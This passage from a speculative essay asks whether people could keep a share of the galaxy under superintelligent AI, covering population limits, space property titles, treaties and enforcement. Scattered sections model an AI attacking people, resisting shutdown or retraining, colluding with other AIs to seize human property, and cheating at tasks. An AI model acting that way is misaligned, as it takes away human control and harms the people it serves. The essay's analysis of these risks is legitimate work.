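Hanson compares the first wave of settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. They would skip projects that take too long to bring benefits, which might include collecting all of a star's light, leaving a lot for slower people who came later. If a second wave travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson admits that he hasn't closely examined slower waves or the chance that colonies might coordinate.

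*Space races* questions how much time evolution would have to act. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, whereas the long-range plan in *Eternity in six hours* uses limited resources and only two or three generations, too few for selection to do much. But that plan doesn't aim for maximum speed, and competitors might choose a different one. Settlers who valued good lives could also race first and live well afterwards, if they kept their original aims during the race. This might slow them down very little.

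Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what competition might do to the minds themselves. Uploads who worked all the time could outcompete those who still wanted friends and hobbies. Others might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until a rich and complicated society contained nobody who was conscious. Bostrom argues that preventing these outcomes could require a singleton that could change which kinds of mind do well, for instance by taxing the most ruthless ones to support the rest.

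In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson likewise holds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, which might be short. His email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) explains that the effort needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the frontier rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Anyone who wants to limit growth therefore has to do it before the first ships leave, and the AI may be the authority best able to do that.

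### What each kind of AI would do

An AI indifferent to people has little reason to spare even a fixed population. Each year, a growing population takes more resources that the AI could use and contains more people who might build a rival. The AI might still keep people alive for some outside reward, but then it would do only what the reward required. The testers Matolcsi imagines ask it to let people live freely on Earth for a billion years, but not to let them settle other star systems.

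If the AI has only slight concern for people, much depends on what exactly it cares about. Take the imaginary AI from earlier that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It loses nothing by preventing a birth, because a person who never exists can't be killed. Each birth would burden it with one more person to keep alive. It could treat everyone now living very well and still make sure that they were the last generation, or allow only enough births to replace the dead.

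If the AI instead gained a point for every person who lived, it would be more than slightly concerned about people. At today's use of sunlight per person, one star could support about 18 billion billion people. The AI would get far more points by using stars to support people than by using them for itself, and far more still if those people were the smallest minds that counted as people and needed the fewest resources.

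Another AI might set aside a fixed billionth of the reachable universe for people, about 20 galaxies. A human population growing by 1 per cent a year would need all of that after about 5,100 years, and the AI would have no reason to give them more. People would run out of room much sooner, because they couldn't travel beyond the nearest stars fast enough to keep up with their growth.

An AI that serves people has the hardest choice, since it can't satisfy both those who want ever larger families and those who want room left for others. If it follows majority votes, the groups that multiply fastest eventually decide. If it does what it thinks best, it may have to refuse what most people ask for. It would also have to raise the matter early, when most people might see no problem. With growth of 1 per cent a year, half of all available resources are still free 70 years before they run out.

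The AI must also decide whether to count people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". An AI that agreed would keep the galaxy for those already alive. An AI that added up well-being would create as many happy digital minds as possible and, in the extreme case, let humanity die out to make room for them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that their paper confuses two ways in which digital minds could outweigh people. A billion digital minds might have a greater claim together than you do, even if none of them has a greater claim individually. An AI that respected individuals equally could still put their combined needs ahead of yours.

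### Caps, shares, ships and uploads

Limits on reproduction sound harsh partly because people reproduce slowly. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that anyone could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this. They might issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to set aside enough money in advance to meet the child's needs. If people could copy themselves, a society might also make the original and all the copies share one vote.

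A cap on births is the only arrangement of this kind that keeps both the population and everyone's share steady. It becomes stricter as people live longer. With ten billion people and an average lifespan of 80 years, the cap is 125 million births a year. If people live for 10,000 years, it is one million. Each couple could still have two children, but most people would seldom meet a child.

A less intrusive possibility is to give each family a fixed share and let it decide how many descendants will divide it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, very tentatively, that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe, or about five million stars. A family that stayed the same size could keep its stars for as long as they shone, but one that started with one person and grew by 1 per cent a year would use them up in about 6,000 years. Its descendants would then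 face a shortage caused by their ancestors' choices, and somebody would have to decide whether to let them starve, take from smaller families or stop them having children after all.

Population growth also affects a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom propose between people and digital minds that get far more well-being out of the same resources. If those minds received 99.99 per cent of everything and people received 0.01 per cent, each side might get more than 90 per cent of what it wanted, because 0.01 per cent would still make people astronomically rich. That is plausible if the human population stays roughly the same. But if it grows by 1 per cent a year, people would exhaust their 0.01 per cent only about 930 years sooner than they would have exhausted the whole. People who expected their population to grow for ever would see the other 99.99 per cent as resources their descendants needed.

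A right to leave would satisfy many people for a while. It works best for those already near the frontier, because anyone born later at the centre has further to go to reach a free star and can never catch up with the frontier by travelling at the speed it moves. The right also favours the fast spreaders in Hanson's model, and an AI may refuse to grant it because those who leave could become rivals it can't watch.

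Finally, people could use fewer resources by living as uploads. If an upload needed only a millionth of what a person needs, the same resources would support population growth of 1 per cent a year for another 1,390 years. But uploads can copy themselves, and if their number doubled every year, they would use up that saving in 20 years. Wages might then fall until they just covered the cost of running a mind, and employers might routinely delete older minds to make room for newer ones.

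| Arrangement | How long can growth of 1% a year continue? | Who loses most? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on births | It can't | People who want large families, and groups whose religion asks for them |
| Fixed share for each family | About 6,000 years with five million stars per person, if they could reach them | Later children of large families |
| Right to leave | A little over 4,000 years at light speed | People born far from the frontier, and anyone who wanted the stars left alone |
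| Cheaper life as uploads | About 1,390 years longer than it otherwise could | People who won't upload, and uploads whose work no longer pays for their hardware |

A society could combine these arrangements, with strict limits on copying from the start and fixed shares for ordinary families. For several thousand years, most parents would not feel the limit. But the shares protect people only if whoever is in charge refuses to enlarge them for growing families, and an AI with any sympathy for hungry children would find that hard.

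### Should anyone take the Sun apart?

A dispute in 2025 showed how people might come into conflict over a star long before stars became scarce. It began with a prediction that a superintelligence would turn at least half of the Sun into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years, and it burns its hydrogen whether or not anyone uses the light. One supporter of dismantling the Sun called it the environmentalist choice, because later generations could turn the machines into something else but could never get back the burnt hydrogen.

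The strongest opponent answered that many people, such as the Amish, will want to live on Earth in their own bodies and have children who do the same. Natural selection on Earth favours such groups, so they probably won't all disappear in 10,000 years. The opponent thought that only something like a dictatorship would take the Sun away from them, and that forcibly making them "wiser" until they agreed would be hardly any better.

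A defender of dismantling proposed that machines light Earth with an artificial sun, so accurately that people on the ground could hardly tell the difference. This would use less than a billionth of the Sun's present output, which is consistent with the share of sunlight Earth receives now. But people who wanted the real Sun would lose it, and everyone on Earth would depend on whoever ran the artificial sun. Also, if the machines slowly removed half of the Sun's mass, its weaker gravity would let Earth drift out to twice its present distance unless they moved it back. Another proposal was to remove two-thirds of the mass, leaving a small red star that could burn for trillions of years. Using mirrors or moving the planets would make up for the weaker light.

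The opponent preferred to use other stars first. People could keep the Sun, build a swarm too thin to notice from Earth, and send probes to dismantle Alpha Centauri and its neighbours. The opponent guessed that this would delay expansion by a few years at most. A defender replied that even a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies, with 80 trillion stars, out of reach forever, and doubted that keeping the real Sun for the Amish was worth that much. On Ord's figures, a two-year delay would lose about six galaxies, or 1.5 trillion stars.

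A swarm around an intact Sun can power the launches, so sparing the Sun needn't cause even the delay assumed in that comparison. If the AI spares the Sun for good, it mainly gives up one star's worth of hydrogen, out of 250 billion stars in this galaxy alone. An AI with even slight concern for people's wishes might accept that loss, but one in a race with rivals might not, because the Sun's hydrogen is close by and the next star is years away.

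But if the groups that love Earth last because they have large families, as the opponent argues from natural selection, they won't fit on Earth for long. At 1 per cent growth a year, they would overheat the planet well before the 10,000 years were up. Even at 0.1 per cent, they would be about 22,000 times as numerous by then. Most of their descendants would have to live in space habitats, where they would need material and energy, and some might want the Sun's hydrogen for themselves.

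## Could law or property secure people a share of the galaxy?

Legal titles to other stars might give people somewhere to go if their families outgrow Earth. Governments would divide up the galaxies before the first probes left, and each owner would decide what to do with their share, as the family trust did with Tau Ceti. Owning stars would be easier for people than commanding the AI, because they would only need it to leave their stars alone and wouldn't have to understand or approve its plans.

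### Two galaxies each

*AI 2040*, the scenario in which people give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, has a supplement called the Space Governance Plan, which the AI Futures Project lists under "Speculative Analysis". According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay that praises most of the scenario but disputes this part, the plan distributes claims to space resources broadly and then lets people sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. It also suggests releasing the resources gradually, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The scenario's epilogue mentions reserving a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement suggests enforcing the claims by putting a nightwatchman on every probe, an idea that Forethought later developed.

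If ten billion people divided the reachable universe equally, each would get two galaxies. If only the first tenth were released, each would get a fifth of a galaxy, or about 50 billion stars. Releasing the rest gradually would let people change the rules for whatever nobody owned yet. But if each gap between releases were ten times as long as the last, the tenth release would come ten billion years from now, when cosmic expansion will have carried most of those galaxies out of reach. Probes would have to occupy them long before then and hold them for owners whom nobody had yet chosen.

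The right to sell is the most disputed rule. It would let someone who never wants to leave Earth exchange two galaxies for a better house. But most buyers would already be rich, so today's wealth would become permanent ownership of the cosmos. The epilogue accepts this, on the grounds that even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* compares the rule to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse. Ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had gained control of the companies.

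One reader of the scenario doubts that most people would sell, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy them out, but that depends on the price. Buying one galaxy from each of ten billion people would cost $1,000 trillion at $100,000 a galaxy, several times the world's yearly output, but only $1 trillion at $100. The Russian example suggests that people may sell cheaply when they can't tell what something is worth.

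*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that the poor would lose years of life as well as luxuries. Energy buys time to live, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. This is true, but even the shorter life would be very long. A machine that could store the hydrogen from one Sun-like star and fuse it slowly could power a human body for more than 10³⁵ years. A family that kept growing would also soon use up the extra galaxies.

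A better objection is that wealth brings power. One reader of the essay points out that people who have more can pay for laws that bring them even more. In the years before superintelligence, people who expect to keep for ever whatever they hold when it arrives also have a reason to grab as much as they can and to fight any safety measure that might delay their reward. The supplement describes a similar problem, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

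*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* therefore proposes that nobody be allowed to sell, mortgage or lease their share. This would block some trades that both sides wanted, but many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. The ban might also protect people from a superintelligence, which could end up owning everything without breaking a law, by making offers that people would be foolish to accept.

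The essay's other proposal is to allot only the resources within 1,000 light years now, and to leave each further 1,000 light years to a later contest or civic process. At the density of stars near the Sun, the first sphere would contain about 17 million stars, or one for every 600 people. The shell around it would contain seven times as many, so most stars would remain open to later generations. One reader objected that people could win the later rounds by cloning themselves. The author replied that all the clones could count as one owner, and that forcing your aims on children who aren't clones might violate their rights. Neither point applies to families that grow large without forcing their aims on their children.

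### Would a superintelligence respect a title?

These schemes assume that property rights will survive. Sceptics say that a title is only an entry in a government database, and that owners keep their property because a state or somebody else will use force to protect it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state. They add that even an AI that cared about everyone might not honour the titles, because it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it was built.

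A defender of property answers that an AI could be neither hostile nor devoted to human welfare. Some companies now train their AIs to follow a specification, a document that describes how the AI should behave. It might tell the AI to serve its users, obey national law and accept changes from a particular board. If a superintelligence followed the spirit of such a document, it would uphold property simply because the law did. A fast transition might also leave too little time for a revolution, and the rich people in charge would not want one. The defender calls this only one of many possible futures, and agrees that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI.

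This is a good answer to the claim that property could survive only under a benevolent AI. But developers would have to make the AI follow the specification even when it was strong enough not to, and critics point out that today's AIs still cheat at programming tasks. The critics also think rules for a question-answering assistant would leave out most of what matters for a superintelligence.

Somebody might also rewrite the specification for their own benefit. The defender thinks the head of a company would need too many accomplices to do this secretly. Critics reply that the whole company might cooperate, or that its head could make the change in small, harmless-looking steps. In the less deadly of *AI 2027*'s two endings, money keeps its value, but even the richest owners rank below the few people who control the AIs. Even if nobody changes the specification, an AI that obeys the law will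 also obey a new law that cancels everyone's property titles.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a way to keep the peace even with misaligned AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they model the relationship as a game in which people and AIs can each try to destroy or disempower the other. By default, they argue, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. The scores below are invented to show how this works:

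| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 3, AI 3 | People 0, AI 4 |
| **People attack** | People 4, AI 0 | People 1, AI 1 |

If the AI expects people to leave it alone, attacking raises its score from 3 to 4. If it expects them to attack, attacking raises its score from 0 to 1. People have the same incentives, and they can attack the AI by switching it off or retraining it. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had attacked.

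Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals, would do little to change this. They would instead give AIs some of the rights companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Without these rights, an AI can't safely do business with people, because a customer can refuse to pay and the AI's owner can take whatever it earns. If AIs had these rights, they and people could make a long series of small deals that benefit both sides, and a war would end those deals.

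Suppose the prospect of this trade adds 2 points to each side's score for peace. Peace is now worth 5 points, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, though, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1 point if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. With these scores, each side should keep the peace if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. Small deals also help, because they let each side learn at little risk whether the other keeps its word.

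The peace becomes less secure as people's work loses value. Once the prospect of trade adds less than 1 point to the AI's score, the AI again gains by attacking. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because even a profitable trade can be worth less to the AI than taking what people have. An AI that is certain to win also has little to fear from people fighting back.

The more people own, the less likely trade alone is to protect it. If they own only Earth, an AI with a galaxy gains very little by robbing them, so even a little trade might give it enough reason not to. If they own half of the reachable universe, trade with them has to be worth as much to the AI as that half.

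Trade might at least delay an attack. Suppose an attack would bring the AI 15 units whenever it came, and the AI values each year's results 5 per cent less than those of the year before. The AI loses 0.75 units by waiting a year, so it will wait as long as a year's trade is worth more than that. If the trade starts at 1 unit a year and loses 10 per cent of its value each year, it is worth 0.73 units after three years, and the AI attacks. A more patient AI would wait longer. But if people saw the attack coming, they would have a reason to strike first while they still could, and an AI that expected this might not wait.

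If AIs had property rights, people could also lose their galaxies without a war. AIs would soon earn far more than people, and they could buy people's claims if people were free to sell them.

### Could people shelter under the AIs' own laws?

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that sharing a law with future robots matters more than sharing values with them. AIs that trade with one another will need rules against theft and violence, and the same rules may protect people, even if they have nothing to sell. Similarly, young workers could easily overpower pensioners and take their savings, but a country that allowed this would make everybody else's savings less secure.

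The usual reply is that AIs could follow these laws among themselves but exclude people, just as people make contracts with each other but not with dogs. Human legal systems have excluded people too. For much of the nineteenth century, English law gave a husband control over most of his wife's property, yet men still trusted the courts to protect their own property.

It would be harder to exclude people if there were no clear line between them and AIs. If some AIs were much weaker than others, the weak ones might object to robbing people because they feared being next. People and AIs might also own companies together, or many citizens might be uploads who had something in common with both. Hanson's argument is fairly strong for a mixed society like this. It doesn't apply under a singleton, which has no equals to keep the peace with. It is also weaker if defence is so easy that an AI doesn't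 need laws to keep its own stars.

### What the law says now

At present, no country can lawfully claim a galaxy, so none can lawfully grant shares of one. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to appropriate outer space or any celestial body through claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Because the article refers to national appropriation, lawyers disagree about whether it also covers private owners. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. But a private title usually needs a state to recognise it, and a state that granted titles to stars would arguably be appropriating them. A plan like the one in *AI 2040* would probably need a new treaty.

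The question already has some practical importance. Salter reports that NASA has promised about $20 billion over seven years for a Moon base, and that SpaceX has described factories there that would build satellites from lunar material. The Space Review finds no general agreement on how the treaty's principles apply to mining. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own space mining laws.

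The later Moon Treaty of 1979 goes further. It requires countries to set up an international system for managing the Moon's resources and sharing the benefits fairly, as O'Brien explains in *Beyond UNISPACE*. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Most interested countries have instead joined one of two rival projects, though only five countries have ever landed on the Moon. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2* counts 76 countries in the American-led Artemis Accords and 13 in the International Lunar Research Station, led by China and Russia.

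On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed space open to exploration, use and permanent settlement by American citizens. Fakti's *Trump Announces Who Owns the Solar System* (2026) points out that the proclamation gives the United States no ownership and doesn't change international law.

In *Why current space race could turn fatal*, Steer compares the Outer Space Treaty to a constitution, which sets out broad principles and leaves the details to rules that are easier to change. Many of those rules don't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) found that someone whose territorial rights in space were violated would have no legal system in which to bring a claim.

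The treaty is a weak restraint on a superintelligence. It binds states, which must supervise what their companies do in space, but an AI that answered to no state would never have agreed to it. A state can also withdraw with one year's notice.

### Restricting early claims

Claims within the Solar System could determine who is strong enough to claim everything else. If solar collectors multiplied as fast as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, a country that started five years after its rival would get only about 1/700 as much power from space as the rival did, even if neither had attacked the other or broken any law.

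In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers ways to prevent this kind of grab. Countries could delay settlement, ban the ownership of some space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone makes a claim. He would also make new global arrangements explicitly temporary, so that the first generation to face these decisions doesn't make them for all later ones.

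Delaying expansion into space by even a century would lose humanity only about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies it could reach. But whoever broke a ban on expansion first might gain an irreversible lead over those who waited. Similarly, when a temporary arrangement expires, those who benefited from it may be strong enough to refuse a new one.

### Who would enforce the rules?

A court could rule that a superintelligence had stolen a star, but someone would have to enforce the ruling. Armies and police could do that only if they, or machines loyal to them, were stronger than the AI. People would have their best chance of making the AI obey the law before the launchers were finished, when governments could still inspect factories and refuse permission to build. Once the AI was stronger than governments, only other AIs could make it obey.

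Those AIs would need to be about as strong as the offender and close enough to act in time. A nightwatchman on every probe might meet both conditions. But the nightwatchmen would also have to want people to keep their stars, and no court could compel them if they didn't. Using nightwatchmen of several designs wouldn't help if they agreed to divide people's property among themselves.

Law would be much more useful with an AI that was willing to follow it. Even a well-meaning AI would need rules to decide which of two families owned Tau Ceti, or whether a sale was valid if a clever buyer had talked the owner into it. Clear rules could also prevent quarrels that might otherwise last for thousands of years. But if the AI was unwilling to follow the law and nothing as strong opposed it, it could take the owners' stars whenever it wanted.
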